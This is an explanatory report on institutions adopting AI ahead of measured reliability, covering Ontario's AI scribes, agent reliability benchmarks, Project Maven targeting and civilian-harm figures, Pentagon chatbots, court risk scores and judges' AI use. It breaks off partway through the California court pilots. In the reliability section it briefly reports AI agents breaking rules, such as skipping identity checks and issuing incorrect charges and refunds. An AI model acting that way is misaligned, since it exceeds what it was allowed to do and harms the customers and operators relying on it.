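# Why institutions adopt AI before its reliability has been shown: militaries, courts, hospitals and finance

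## What does it mean for adoption to run ahead of measured reliability?

In April 2025 the Canadian province of Ontario opened a list of 20 approved vendors from whom doctors and other health workers could buy AI scribes, programs that listen to a consultation and draft the medical note. In the province's tests before approval, all 20 vendors' scribes had produced notes with errors, and 12 had recorded a different drug from the one the doctor prescribed, according to the Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026).

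Militaries, courts, hospitals and financial firms have all used AI on live cases when tests of that use were missing, had discouraging results or measured something else. "Adoption ahead of evidence" means using a system, at a given depth, before tests of that use have shown the reliability it needs. Measured reliability is how dependably a system does a stated task in tests that have already been run. It can differ from the system's actual reliability, since an untested system may turn out to be excellent.

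Adoption is usually measured as a count of users and reliability as a percentage of correct answers, so comparing the two numbers directly isn't very informative. To be comparable, they must refer to the same task, in the same setting, with the same stakes.

### How deep adoption goes

Adoption depth has four steps. A hospital that buys a scribe might pass through them like this:

| Step | In the hospital | What would show it |
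|---|---|---|
| Access | Every doctor has a licence | Contracts and accounts |
| Occasional use | Some doctors try it on some visits | Logs of who opened it |
| Routine use | Most notes start as the scribe's draft | Share of notes drafted this way |
| Dependence | Clinics have lengthened their patient lists and cannot keep up without it | What happens in an outage |

Most published figures describe the top two rows. "Number of users" counts a doctor who opens the scribe once a month the same as one who uses it for every patient. "Share that has ever used it" is worse, because for a fixed group of people it can never fall, since anyone who tried the scribe once and gave up is still counted. Suppose the hospital has 1,000 doctors and licences for all of them, 600 have tried the scribe, and 80 use it for most of their patients. The hospital can truthfully announce 1,000 licences or 60% uptake,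 although only 8% of its doctors use the scribe routinely.

Ontario's civil service shows how much access to an AI tool can differ from its use. Microsoft Copilot Chat was the only generative AI website the government had approved for its staff. The Auditor General of Ontario found that it made up 6% of staff use of such sites between April and August 2025, while unapproved sites made up the other 94%. Counting the people with access to Copilot Chat would have overstated reliance on it and missed most of the staff's use of generative AI sites.

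According to Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it*, Stanford's AI Index for 2026 found that AI is reaching mainstream adoption faster than the personal computer or the internet did. This doesn't show how much people use AI once they adopt it, because opening a chatbot account takes a minute and is a much smaller commitment than buying a computer was in the 1980s.

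User counts can also understate how much an institution depends on AI. A fraud filter that screens every card payment has hardly any users, but the bank could not run without it.

### What reliability consists of

Most tests of AI report accuracy, the average share of tasks a system gets right. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues argue in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) that accuracy leaves out most of what engineers mean by "reliable". They study AI agents, which take actions such as searching the web or issuing a refund, and they borrow four dimensions of reliability from aviation, nuclear power and other fields where failures can kill people.

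Consistency is whether the agent gets the same result when it repeats a task under the same conditions, and whether it takes similar steps at a similar cost. Robustness is whether it keeps working when conditions change, such as when a tool times out, a database returns its columns in a new order, or a user words the request differently. Predictability is how well the agent's stated confidence tracks whether it is right. When it reports 80% confidence, it should be right about 80% of the time, and it should report higher confidence on the tasks it gets right than on the ones it gets wrong. Safety here means only how often the agent breaks a rule, such as by skipping an identity check, and how much harm follows.

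For outcome consistency they give a formula. Run every task several times and call the share of successful runs $p$. The task's score is then

$$(2p - 1)^2$$

and the agent's outcome consistency is the average of these scores over all its tasks.

Outcome consistency measures how often an agent gets the same result when it repeats a task, whether that result is success or failure. A task scores 1 if the agent succeeds in all five runs or fails in all five, 0.36 if it succeeds in four, and 0 if successes and failures are evenly split. Princeton's *Benchmark* page for GAIA, one of the two tests in the study, lists an agent with 12.9% accuracy that fails so consistently that its outcome consistency is 0.84, the same as that of the agent with 79.2% accuracy.

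Two systems can both average 90% but differ in consistency. A steady system always succeeds on 90% of tasks and always fails on the rest, while an erratic one has a 90% chance of success on every task. A benchmark that runs each task once cannot distinguish them, but the formula gives the steady system a score of 1 and the erratic one $(2 \times 0.9 - 1)^2 = 0.64$. If a randomly chosen task is run eight times, the erratic system has only a 43% chance of succeeding every time ($0.9^8$), compared with 90% for the steady system. After a trial or two of each task, the buyer also knows which ones not to give the steady system.

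Steady systems also have disadvantages. Over eight different tasks picked at random, both systems have the same 43% chance of making no mistakes. The erratic system's mistakes are easier to catch, because if its errors are independent, the majority answer from three runs will be right about 97% of the time. Repeating a task doesn't help the steady system, which makes the same mistake each time. If it fails on patients with a particular accent, it will fail on them every time.

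### How much reliability has improved

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks. The 165 questions from GAIA require web browsing, file handling and multi-step reasoning. τ-bench simulates an airline's customer service desk, where the agent can change bookings and pay refunds. The team used only the 26 of its 50 tasks that had passed an earlier check for errors. Each agent did each task five times under identical settings. The team then reworded the instructions, injected technical faults with a probability of 0.2, and changed the format of the data. They also asked the agents how confident they were and had another model check the logs for broken rules.

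Accuracy climbed steadily over the 24 months of releases, while reliability rose moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA. Across the 15 agents on Princeton's public *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, accuracy ranges from 16.7% to 80.0%, but the overall reliability score ranges only from 0.69 to 0.87. That score averages consistency, robustness and predictability. The Princeton team reports safety separately so that averaging does not hide rare disasters. On GAIA, two of the newest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, were no more reliable than their predecessors.

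Progress was uneven across the dimensions. Most agents handled technical faults well, but some could still perform worse when an instruction was reworded without changing its meaning. Agents got better at estimating their overall success rate, but on GAIA they did not get noticeably better at predicting which particular tasks they would fail, which is what a person needs to know when deciding what to check. Recent models broke rules less often, and their most common remaining violations were incorrect charges and refunds.

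Reliability lags accuracy, but by somewhat less than the two raw ranges suggest. The least reliable agent already scored 0.69, which left only 0.31 to gain, and the most reliable agent gained about 58% of that. For accuracy, the best score covered about 76% of the distance between the lowest score and 1. *AI agents are getting more capable, but reliability is lagging* (Kahn, 2026) reported a wider gap, with reliability improving half as fast as accuracy on one benchmark and a seventh as fast on the other. Those ratios come from an early draft, whose formula gave a score of zero to every task with mixed results. The team has since corrected it.

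A more basic objection is that a system that is always right is also always consistent, so with enough accuracy there would be no need to measure reliability separately. Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan accept that this holds as accuracy approaches 100%. In *New Paper*, a blog post on the early draft, they say that for unsupervised, high-stakes work, reliability stops being a separate worry at 99.9% to 99.999% accuracy. They doubt that agents are on track for that, and they list the ways they could be wrong. One is that a straight line through their own data would reach full reliability in about three years. They don't expect a straight line, because they think going from 99% to 99.9% will be about as hard as going from 90% to 99%.

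### Easy questions, asked again and again

Several generations of models have come out since. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a Google study from November, tested 18 mostly newer models on 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many of the mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 families of four close variants. Each model answered every question six times, without tools. From those answers the researchers calculated the chance that a model gets a question right on a single try, and the chance that it gets all four variants in a family right four times each, or 16 correct answers out of 16.

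| Model | Single try | At least once in 4 tries | All 4 tries | All 16 tries across a family |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.9% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 97.9% | 95.6% | 85.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 95.3% | 91.5% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 94.2% | 87.8% | 63.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 83.6% | 52.6% | 18.6% |

The five best models scored 96% to 98% on a single try and averaged 85.8% on the 16-try measure. Some of that drop is arithmetic, because one error in 16 tries fails the whole family. If GPT-6.2 Astra's errors were random, its 97.8% would fall to about 70% over 16 tries. It scored 92.4% because its errors are concentrated in the same few questions. When asked one question four times, it was right at least once 97.9% of the time and right every time 97.5% of the time, so it is very close to the steady system in the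 worked example. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, at 83.6% and 52.6%, is much closer to the erratic one. So the best current model is highly consistent on short, easy questions, and its remaining errors are repeated failures on the same questions, mostly in reading pictures. These questions do not test whether the same holds for long tasks with many steps.

The failure rates also don't measure how often models fail in everyday use, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model had got wrong while they were writing the test.

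### Reliable compared with whom?

Missing one family in seven on questions about coffee mugs is less damning when compared with how people did. Human raters without calculators or search got 90.8% of the original questions right, and the best models did better than that on a single try.

The comparison is rough because the choice of questions affected both scores. The researchers discarded questions that fewer than three of four raters solved, which raised the human score from 80.3% to 90.8%, and chose questions that models tend to get wrong, which lowered the models' score. The human score is also not directly comparable with the models' 85.8%, because the raters answered each question once and did not have to give 16 right answers in a row. If their errors were random at the observed rate, they would do so about 21% of the time.

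The right comparison for an AI tool is the human baseline, meaning how well people do the same task under the same conditions, because the institution's alternative is to have people do it. A clinic without an AI scribe still needs notes, and a tired doctor writes them. Doctors make mistakes too, so requiring perfection would rule them out as well. Notes from 12 of 20 AI scribes contained a wrong drug. To know whether that is worse than current practice, someone would have to give doctors the same two recordings and count their errors.

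An AI system can also fall short of the baseline. If it is right 97% of the time and trained staff are right 99.9% of the time, it makes thirty times as many mistakes as they do. Sometimes the AI would replace another machine rather than a person. A new flight computer, for example, should be judged against aviation regulators' target of no more than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours, not against a pilot's error rate.

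Average scores don't establish reliability either. In *Humanity's First Exam*, people were least accurate on arithmetic and logic and most accurate on pictures, while models showed the reverse order. A person and a model with equal scores will therefore fail on different cases, and colleagues used to human mistakes may not check the cases the model gets wrong.

### Three situations that people confuse

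People call an AI system "unproven" in three quite different situations, and the right response differs in each.

Sometimes institutions adopt AI that has not been tested for its intended use. Ontario asked vendors of AI scribes to describe their safeguards against bias but did not ask for test results, so the approval process did not measure how the scribes handle, for instance, a patient with a strong accent. They might do well or badly with such patients, so the missing measurement is only a reason to test them.

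Sometimes an institution adopts a system that tests have shown to do worse than people. An accuracy test of Maven, the US military's program for picking out targets in images, had this result. Using Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite for the kind of question in *Humanity's First Exam*, where it scored 68.7%, would be another such case. The institution may still have its reasons, such as speed or a shortage of staff, but it can no longer honestly say that the system's reliability is unknown.

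Adoption ahead of measured reliability is hardest to notice when good tests give reassuring results but cover a narrower task than the one the system ends up doing. Ontario's planned facial recognition service for checking identity had undergone vendor tests, but the 2022 test used 214 people, too few according to the vendor's own report, and a 2023 test of its defence against faked faces covered only ages 18 to 30 and 51 to 70. The gap can also be much subtler. In one family of spatial questions in *Humanity's First Exam*, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, but the models gave only 11 wrong answers in 324 attempts on the other three variants combined, so a buyer who had tested only those three would have seen few errors.

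The same gap can open when reliance grows, even if the software doesn't change. Rabanser and colleagues point out that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant but an unacceptable replacement for one. A clinic that tested its AI scribe as an occasional aid, with the doctor reading every line, has not tested what happens when patient lists are longer and the doctor reads in a hurry. Products also change after they are tested. The consultant Will Falk, quoted in Canadian Healthcare Technology (2026), objected that newer and better systems had appeared since Ontario's scribe evaluation.

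## How far ahead of testing have militaries deployed AI?

The US Defense Department launched Project Maven, a programme for finding people, vehicles and other objects in surveillance imagery, in April 2017 and sent the first software to war zones that December. By September 2026 more than 100,000 people were using the targeting platform that grew out of Maven. In the most widely quoted public test, Maven had correctly identified about 60% of objects, compared with 84% for human analysts.

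Much of what the public knows about Maven comes from one book, *Project Maven* (2026) by the Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson. In *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, a review of the book, Kraus (2026) notes that the programme has been exempt from freedom-of-information requests for years and that its budget is classified. Kraus also wonders whether the programme's leaders sometimes gave Manson a curated view. The Pentagon may have run better tests and kept them secret, so outsiders can only judge how far Maven's deployment is ahead of the tests they can see.

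### From a white dot to a targeting platform

The Pentagon's Maven programme began with a demonstration. For $120,000, a startup trained a model on unclassified drone videos to put a white dot on the screen whenever a certain object appeared. This impressed Robert Work, then deputy secretary of defense, who approved the programme and wanted AI in the field by the end of the year. Drones were filming far more than analysts could watch. In *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), Manson recalled a case in which five people stared at drone feeds all day and still missed a lot.

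The team met Work's deadline after six months of research and development, according to Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven*. A December 2017 Defense One article, reposted by UAS Vision, described a trial in the Middle East. The software correctly identified people, cars and types of building about 60% of the time after a few days, and about 80% after just over a week and a handful of updates.

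Users in Somalia, where Maven arrived the same month, had more trouble with it. Manson told Hendrix (2026), in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, that the software assessed each frame of video separately, so its marks flickered on and off, and that it marked far too much. The analysts soon stopped using it. They tried again after Maven sent someone who knew their work, and during a live raid an algorithm detected a person hiding in the bushes whom no human screener had seen. Even then, Kraus reports, more than half of its detections were wrong. *Point, click, destroy* (2026), another review of the book, reports that the early algorithms labelled some clouds as flying school buses.

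The team chose Somalia partly because a member knew a commander there, and partly because a failure there would upset fewer people. The risk was therefore low for the programme, but not for Somali civilians, whom the software might mistake for fighters.

In 2018 Maven spread to more than 60 sites, at least eight of them in Afghanistan, where the software mistook trees for people and rocks for buildings. The military had deployed it before showing that it was reliable, but relied on it little. Many potential users were reluctant to use it, and the operators in Somalia had been able to disconnect it and carry on as before.

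The US military came to rely more on Maven after Google, an early contractor, declined to renew its contract following staff protests. The data company Palantir then built the platform now called Maven Smart System. From 2020 the Army's 18th Airborne Corps, a unit that deploys at short notice, developed it further in a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon. In the first, soldiers and Marines used satellite images and an algorithm to find an inflatable tank in the open. According to Republic World's *US Army's Scarlet Dragon Experiments Revolutionize Targeting with Maven Smart System*, passing a target to a missile system took over 12 hours at first and later took under a minute.

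*Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) describes 90-day cycles of exercises in which soldiers tried each version of the software, gave feedback and eventually fired live rounds at practice targets. The corps' commander judged progress by how efficient targeting became. Such exercises quickly show whether a crew can get from an image to a shot, but they show much less about how often the software would confuse a farm truck with a missile launcher in a populated area.

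### What the system does, and where people decide

Maven Smart System is a decision-support system, meaning that it informs or recommends while a person formally decides. Pieced together from Probasco and the reviews of Manson's book, a strike goes roughly like this:

1. The platform combines data from satellites, drones, radar, phones and other sources. It now takes in more than 179 feeds, according to GZERO Media (2026).
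2. Computer-vision models, which recognise objects in images, mark possible targets on a map.
3. Analysts review the marks, identify the objects and establish where they are.
4. Staff filter out whatever they may not lawfully attack and rank the rest.
5. The software works out which aircraft or unit with suitable weapons is closest.
6. A commander approves the strike, and a unit fires.
7. Analysts examine the damage and record it in the platform.

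Manson counted six points in the military's decision cycle where people took part. According to her reporting from 2023 and 2024, computers were replacing people at three of them, and a person was becoming a supervisor at another. A commander still made the final decision to strike. Pentagon policy requires only "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which could mean supervision, although officials often promise that a human will always be in the loop.

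Object recognition is only the second step in the list. A mistake there need not hurt anyone, because an analyst can reject it, and a strike can still be wrong when the recognition is correct. In October 2019, during the raid that killed the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, Maven detected a vehicle near the Syrian village of Barisha that human observers had missed. The ground commander called in an attack, which killed two men and blew off a third man's arm. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) recounts that the survivor told the US broadcaster NPR they were farm labourers driving home from an olive press. The US military rejected his claim. If he was telling the truth, Maven correctly detected a vehicle, and the fatal error was treating it as hostile, which a better object detector would not have prevented.

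### What the 60% figure measures

Bloomberg published the comparison with human analysts in early 2024. *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting*, a summary of that report, states that Maven correctly identified about 60% of objects, while analysts working with the 18th Airborne Corps identified 84%. The summary adds that Maven's training data emphasised deserts and that its success rate dropped elsewhere, but it does not give the date of the tests, the number of images or the weather conditions. It also does not make clear whether people and software saw the same images, which a proper human baseline would require.

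Other figures show how much the result depends on place:

| Place | Reported result | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Middle East, December 2017 | About 60% correct, then about 80% after a week | UAS Vision |
| Somalia, early use | More than half of detections wrong | Kraus |
| Afghanistan | 70% success | *Point, click, destroy* |
| Philippines | 30% success, with the same models | *Point, click, destroy* |
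| Ukraine, long after deployment | Ten false detections per square kilometre | *Point, click, destroy* |

The models that did well in Afghanistan had been trained to detect people against dusty yellow ground, but in the Philippines people walked in front of green jungle. Maven's first director, General Jack Shanahan, expected this problem. IBTimes UK quoted him as saying that the first five days of a deployment were important for refining the algorithm, because a new location might have more scrub, fewer buildings or animals that were missing from the training videos. So, by design, part of the testing in each new place happened after the software arrived.

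These figures also count different things. An object detector can miss something real or mark something that isn't there, and two standard measures keep the errors apart:

$$\text{recall} = \frac{\text{real objects found}}{\text{all real objects}} \qquad \text{precision} = \frac{\text{real objects found}}{\text{all detections}}$$

The 60% appears to be recall, the share of real targets found, while "more than half of detections wrong" means that precision, the share of detections that are correct, was below 50%. A system can do tolerably on one measure and terribly on the other. Suppose 50 tanks are hidden in 100 square kilometres. With 60% recall, the software finds 30 of them. At ten false detections per square kilometre, it also produces 1,000 false marks, so only about 3% of its marks are tanks and someone has to discard the rest. This is only an illustration, because the recall and false-detection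 figures come from different tests.

A detector that finds only 60% of objects can still be useful. In one case an analyst took 40 seconds to notice a shepherd walking into view just before a drone strike. When the team ran Maven on the same video, it detected him in under a second. Software and analysts will also find more together if they miss different objects. If the software misses 40% and analysts miss 16%, the misses are independent, and the analysts still search the whole image carefully, together they would miss about 6% and find 94%. But analysts who check only the places the software has marked can find at most 60%, compared with 84% alone. A test of Maven as people use it would score analysts with and without the software, which the published comparison doesn't do.

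### Retraining in Ukraine, and holding back at sea

After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, Maven was used in conditions its models had not been trained on. The models performed poorly in snow and on tanks, especially those whose turrets had been blown off. The Americans gathered new satellite images, asked Microsoft and Amazon for better algorithms and retrained models overnight, partly on images of the long column of tanks heading for Kyiv. They cut the number of algorithms from more than 1,500 to about two dozen.

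By May the 18th Airborne Corps was regularly sending Ukraine "points of interest", a name that avoided the word "target" and the suggestion that the US was fighting Russia directly. It shared 70 on some days and 267 on the busiest, though these totals don't show how many turned out to be real targets. Ukraine's forces sometimes acted on the points within seconds. Manson judges that the AI still wasn't good enough, but that Maven Smart System as a whole gave its supporters a strong argument inside the Pentagon.

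NATO bought its own version of the platform in 2025. Israel has also used AI systems to help select targets in Gaza. One of them, Lavender, is a database of suspected militants.

The US has been slower to put target recognition on weapons that would steer themselves. It repurposed Maven's algorithms to recognise Chinese warships from drones, and they sometimes worked in demonstrations. But Manson told Bateman that automatic target recognition has not succeeded on these drones. Spray on a camera lens could make an algorithm lose a ship, and commercial drone makers preferred their own software. In a separate test, an autonomous boat under tow switched itself into autonomous mode and threw the towing boat's captain into the water. The testers stopped and wrote new safety procedures. People in the programme told Manson that the US would tolerate more mistakes at sea, where a miss hits water,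 than in a city.

### Did civilian harm rise after Maven arrived?

Airwars, a group that records civilian harm in war, has tracked alleged US strikes in Somalia since 2007. In November 2026 it published Shabibi's comparison of the two years before Maven's arrival there with the two years after. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven AI Rollout in Somalia Was Followed by a Threefold Rise* (2026) gives the counts, from which the last row follows:

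| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed, at least | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes with reported civilian casualties | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |
| Civilian deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |

Deaths tripled mainly because the US carried out more than twice as many strikes. Deaths per strike rose by about a third.

Other things changed besides Maven. Shortly before it arrived, President Trump declared part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". His administration loosened the rules for strikes there, which had required near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. It also let lower-level commanders approve strikes, and the military came to use more private contractors. Any of these changes could have raised both the number of strikes and the harm from each one. The comparison includes no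 similar region where the rules changed but Maven was absent, so it cannot separate the causes.

The Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI, and perhaps few of the early ones did, since operators in Somalia had disconnected the software. But Maven was supposed to find more targets and speed up attacks, so we would expect more strikes if it worked. It could have caused part of the increase even if it never misidentified anyone.

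Shabibi concludes more narrowly that there is no evidence for advocates' claims that AI reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. That is fair, but with the records missing, neither an improvement nor a deterioration would be visible. A list of strikes showing which ones used Maven would allow a much better comparison.

Manson's book also gives lower accuracy figures than the test's 60%. According to Bot Mutiny, the first generation of models scored below 30% in new terrain with uncertain conditions, and at times below 10%. These figures may not apply to Somalia, because the first models were trained on thousands of hours of drone footage from there.

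### The Iran campaign and the Pentagon's case

The US used Maven on a larger scale than ever before in Operation Epic Fury, its 2026 campaign against Iran. US Central Command, which ran the campaign, said it hit 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Its commander said AI tools were cutting some processes from hours or days to seconds. Central Command did not name the tools, but Manson reported that they included Maven and Claude, a language model made by Anthropic. Claude was speeding up the steps that lead to a decision, not finding targets in images.

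Officials cite speed, scale and demand as evidence that Maven works. At a conference in September, Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, credited it with helping to strike 13,000 targets in 38 days and called the result "magic on the battlefield" (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). Another official, James Mazol, said there that the number of users had doubled from about 50,000 in January and that "everybody wants this".

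According to Probasco's research, about 20 people in the 18th Airborne Corps used Maven to match the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war that had more than 2,000 staff and a reputation as the most efficient in US history. Army leaders then hoped to make 1,000 "high-quality decisions" an hour, including decisions to dismiss targets. If 20 people shared that work equally, each decision would get 72 seconds of one person's time.

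It is harder to say how much of the 13,000 is due to AI. That total averages about 340 targets a day, and GZERO Media reports that Maven could process around 1,000 a day before it included language models and 5,000 afterwards. For most of the campaign, then, a shortage of aircraft, munitions or worthwhile targets may have limited the pace, while processing speed may have mattered more in the first days.

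None of these figures gives the share of strikes that hit what the military thought it was hitting. Palantir says its technology helps protect civilians in war. One Maven team member has argued that ten civilians killed in Kabul in 2021, in a US drone strike carried out without Maven, would have lived if the military had adopted its AI sooner. The argument is plausible because people make terrible targeting mistakes unaided, but checking it would require the error rates of strikes with and without the software. In April 2026 Manson told Hendrix it was not yet clear how the military would investigate mistakes in Iran or how much of the record it could audit.

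Meanwhile, the military is becoming dependent on Maven. In March the deputy defense secretary ordered officials to make it a program of record, with its own place in the budget, by the end of the fiscal year. It has already replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems, the Pentagon's AI chief said in *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (Croxton, 2026). Commanders who distrust Maven will have few alternatives once those systems are gone.

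People can depend on the platform without depending on its image recognition, however. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* notes that Palantir's documentation lists six basic capabilities, one of which is computer-vision detection. Some of the 100,000 users may need little more than a shared map. The 60% score did not cover everything the platform does, and favorable reports about the platform are weak evidence that its detections are accurate.

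### Office work on GenAI.mil

Far more military staff use AI for desk work. GenAI.mil, which the Pentagon opened in December 2025, gives them chatbots for writing, research and work with their own documents. It began with Google's Gemini, and by September 2026 the department was opening ChatGPT and Grok to 3 million military and civilian workers (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access*). More than 2 million people used the platform in one week that month (Graham, 2026, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*).

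Even a weekly count doesn't show how heavily people use the platform. In June, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, said that 1.5 million of its 3.5 million people were using AI "every day", up from 80,000 users in December, according to DefenseScoop (2026). Figures from a few weeks earlier make that hard to believe. CDO Magazine's *Pentagon Expands GenAI.mil as AI Adoption Accelerates Across Military Operations* (2026) put the platform at 1.3 million users and more than 57 million prompts since its launch. That is about 44 prompts per user in more than five months, or roughly two a week. Many users joined late, and Michael may have been counting other AI tools too, but the typical user in May probably used the platform only occasionally.

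DefenseScoop (2026) reported that staff had also built 100,000 AI agents on the platform by April, but the total doesn't show how many are used regularly.

Officials mostly praise AI for help with paperwork. According to Fortune (2026), Michael gave the example of a report to Congress that would take staff 200 hours but that AI could draft in five. Another official said that a short-staffed team had used GenAI.mil for such a report and called it their best in five years. Weaker evidence of reliability is easier to justify for reports than for missiles, because staff can review a report before sending it and correct it afterwards. Mistakes still matter, because Congress uses these reports to oversee the military. Staff who spend 200 hours writing a report also check many of its facts, and Michael's figure doesn't show how much of that checking still happens when AI writes the draft.

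## How far have courts gone, and what did tests of their tools find?

The first AI tools that many courts in the United States adopted were statistical scores that estimate whether a defendant will commit another crime or miss a court date. These scores changed judges' decisions less than supporters hoped or critics feared. Since 2023, judges and their staff have also been trying generative AI, mostly for legal research. They use it more sparingly than the scores, and researchers have tested it less thoroughly.

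### Risk scores before trial

To build a risk score, statisticians take the records of past defendants, check who was later arrested or missed court, and work out which facts predicted it. They then turn those facts into points. The Public Safety Assessment, one of the best-known scores, uses nine facts about a defendant's age, current charge and record. Four of them determine the score for missing court:

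| Fact | Points |
|---|---|
| Another charge was pending at the time of the arrest | 1 |
| Any earlier conviction | 1 |
| Missed court dates in the past two years | 2 for one, 4 for two or more |
| A missed court date more than two years ago | 1 |

A defendant with a pending charge, an old conviction and one recent missed court date gets 4 points out of 7. The court converts the points to a score from 1 to 6. The judge sees this score next to a score for new arrests and a warning flag for violence, and decides whether to release the defendant and on what terms.

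The most famous accuracy test was of COMPAS, a commercial score that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend. In *The accuracy, fairness, and limits of predicting recidivism*, Dressel and Farid (2018) checked it against records from Broward County, Florida, where about 45% of defendants reoffended within two years. COMPAS was right about 65% of the time, while predicting that nobody would reoffend would have been right about 55% of the time. A formula using only age and number of earlier convictions did as well as COMPAS, which could use up to 137 facts about a defendant.

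Dressel and Farid also asked people recruited online to predict reoffending from short descriptions of the defendants. Individuals were right 62% of the time on average, and the majority view of 20 people was right 67% of the time. But participants learned after each case whether they had been right, which judges rarely do. *The limits of human predictions of recidivism* (Lin and colleagues, 2020) repeated the experiment without that feedback, and people did worse than the algorithms. So an algorithm with a mediocre score may still predict better than unaided people, although neither study tested judges.

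Average accuracy also did not show how errors differed between groups. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that, among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS had labelled Black people as higher risk nearly twice as often as white people. The maker of COMPAS replied that a given score meant about the same chance of reoffending for both groups. Both claims were correct, and an imperfect score cannot equalise both measures when two groups reoffend at different rates.

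These errors matter only if judges act on the scores. In 2011 a Kentucky law made risk assessment compulsory in every bail decision. Stevenson (2018), in *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action*, studied more than a million cases there and found that judges changed how they set bail but released only slightly more people. The effect then faded as judges returned to their old habits. Missed court dates and crime before trial also rose slightly.

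A randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, gave similar results. The court showed the judge the Public Safety Assessment in some cases and withheld it in others. *Experimental evaluation of algorithm-assisted human decision-making* (Imai and colleagues, 2023) found in preliminary data that seeing the assessment made little overall difference to the judge's decisions or to what defendants did afterwards. A later analysis, *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael and colleagues, 2024), found that the assessment did not make the judge's bail decisions more accurate, and that following it alone would have made them worse.

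All of these studies use data from the 2010s, but their findings may stay relevant longer than those from tests of chatbots, because a table of points doesn't improve with every new generation of models.

### How many judges use generative AI?

The best evidence comes from a survey of US federal judges in December 2025. According to Northwestern University's *Federal Judges Report Broad Adoption of AI Tools*, researchers picked 502 judges at random and 112 answered. Of those, 61.6% had used at least one AI tool in their judicial work, but only 22.4% used one weekly or daily. LawNext gives the full breakdown, from which the number of judges follows:

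| How often | Share | Judges |
|---|---|---|
| Daily | 5.4% | 6 |
| Weekly | 17.0% | 19 |
| Monthly | 19.6% | 22 |
| Rarely | 19.6% | 22 |
| Never | 38.4% | 43 |

The headline figure therefore includes 22 judges who rarely use the tools. Some of them may not consider themselves users, because 50.9% of judges said in answer to another question that they did not use AI in their work.

The researchers drew the sample at random, but 390 of the 502 judges didn't reply. The share of the whole sample that had used AI could be anywhere from 14%, if none of those 390 had, to 91%, if all of them had, though neither extreme is likely. If they had used AI at half the rate of the judges who answered, the share would be 38%, well short of a majority. The margin of error of about nine percentage points doesn't account for this, because it applies only if the judges who answered resemble those who didn't.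 The researchers warn that judges with strong opinions about AI may have been more likely to respond, which could make the figure too high or too low.

Dozens of federal judges in the survey had used AI, and among those who answered, occasional use was more common than routine use, but the survey can't show that most federal judges had used it.

Judges most often used AI for legal research (30%), followed by document review (15.5%). Few used it for work where an error would do the most harm. About two judges (1.8%) used it to draft orders, opinions or other documents for filing, and the same share used it to "make decisions".

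The judges knew less about their staff's use of AI. One was "not certain whether they use any type of AI". Another described a law clerk who wrote a memo and then, out of curiosity, asked an AI tool for its own version, in which 10 of the 11 cases cited were fake.

### Two withdrawn rulings

In the summer of 2025, two federal judges, Julien Neals in New Jersey and Henry Wingate in Mississippi, withdrew rulings that contained AI errors. According to *An AI Playground for the Courts* (Ho and Martin, 2026), one of the rulings attributed invented quotations to the defendants and described motions to dismiss as denied when judges had granted them. Both judges acknowledged that people in their chambers had used AI in drafting the rulings.

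Neals blamed an intern and banned AI from research and drafting in his chambers, according to Bloomberg Government's *Judges’ AI Blunders Spark Debate on Technology Use in Courts* (2025). The survey question about judges' own drafting would not have counted this kind of use, because the judge hadn't written the text.

Two rulings are too few to estimate how often AI puts errors into judgments. Lawyers have a strong reason to check the other side's citations, but they may be slower to suspect the judge's. A party harmed by such an error can appeal but probably can't sue the judge, because a federal court has upheld judges' immunity even where a judge allegedly left a whole ruling to AI (Tom's Hardware, *Judge allegedly outsourced entire ruling to AI and still can't be sued*).

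Other judges think a ban is the wrong response. Xavier Rodriguez, a federal judge in Texas who co-wrote the survey, wrote a 130-page ruling in the usual way and then had an AI tool draft the findings of fact for comparison. He told Bloomberg Government that a checked AI draft could have given the parties an answer in two months instead of ten. A fair test of AI in court would count both the harm an eight-month delay does to the people waiting and the errors that remain after checking.

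### The Learned Hand pilots

Two large California courts have gone further and bought an AI clerk from a startup called Learned Hand. The software combines language models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Judges and their staff upload the papers in a case, and the software organises the record, researches the law, analyses the arguments, drafts text and checks citations, according to Learned Hand's announcement. It tailors this work to the type of motion (a party's request to the court).

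CalMatters' *California judges are testing a new AI clerk* sets out the two contracts:

| | Los Angeles County | Riverside County |
|---|---|---|
| Contract | About $314,000 | $10,000 |
| Users | Six judges and their research attorneys | Seven civil and probate attorneys |
| Main uses | Research, summaries of motions, help with draft tentative rulings | Research memos |

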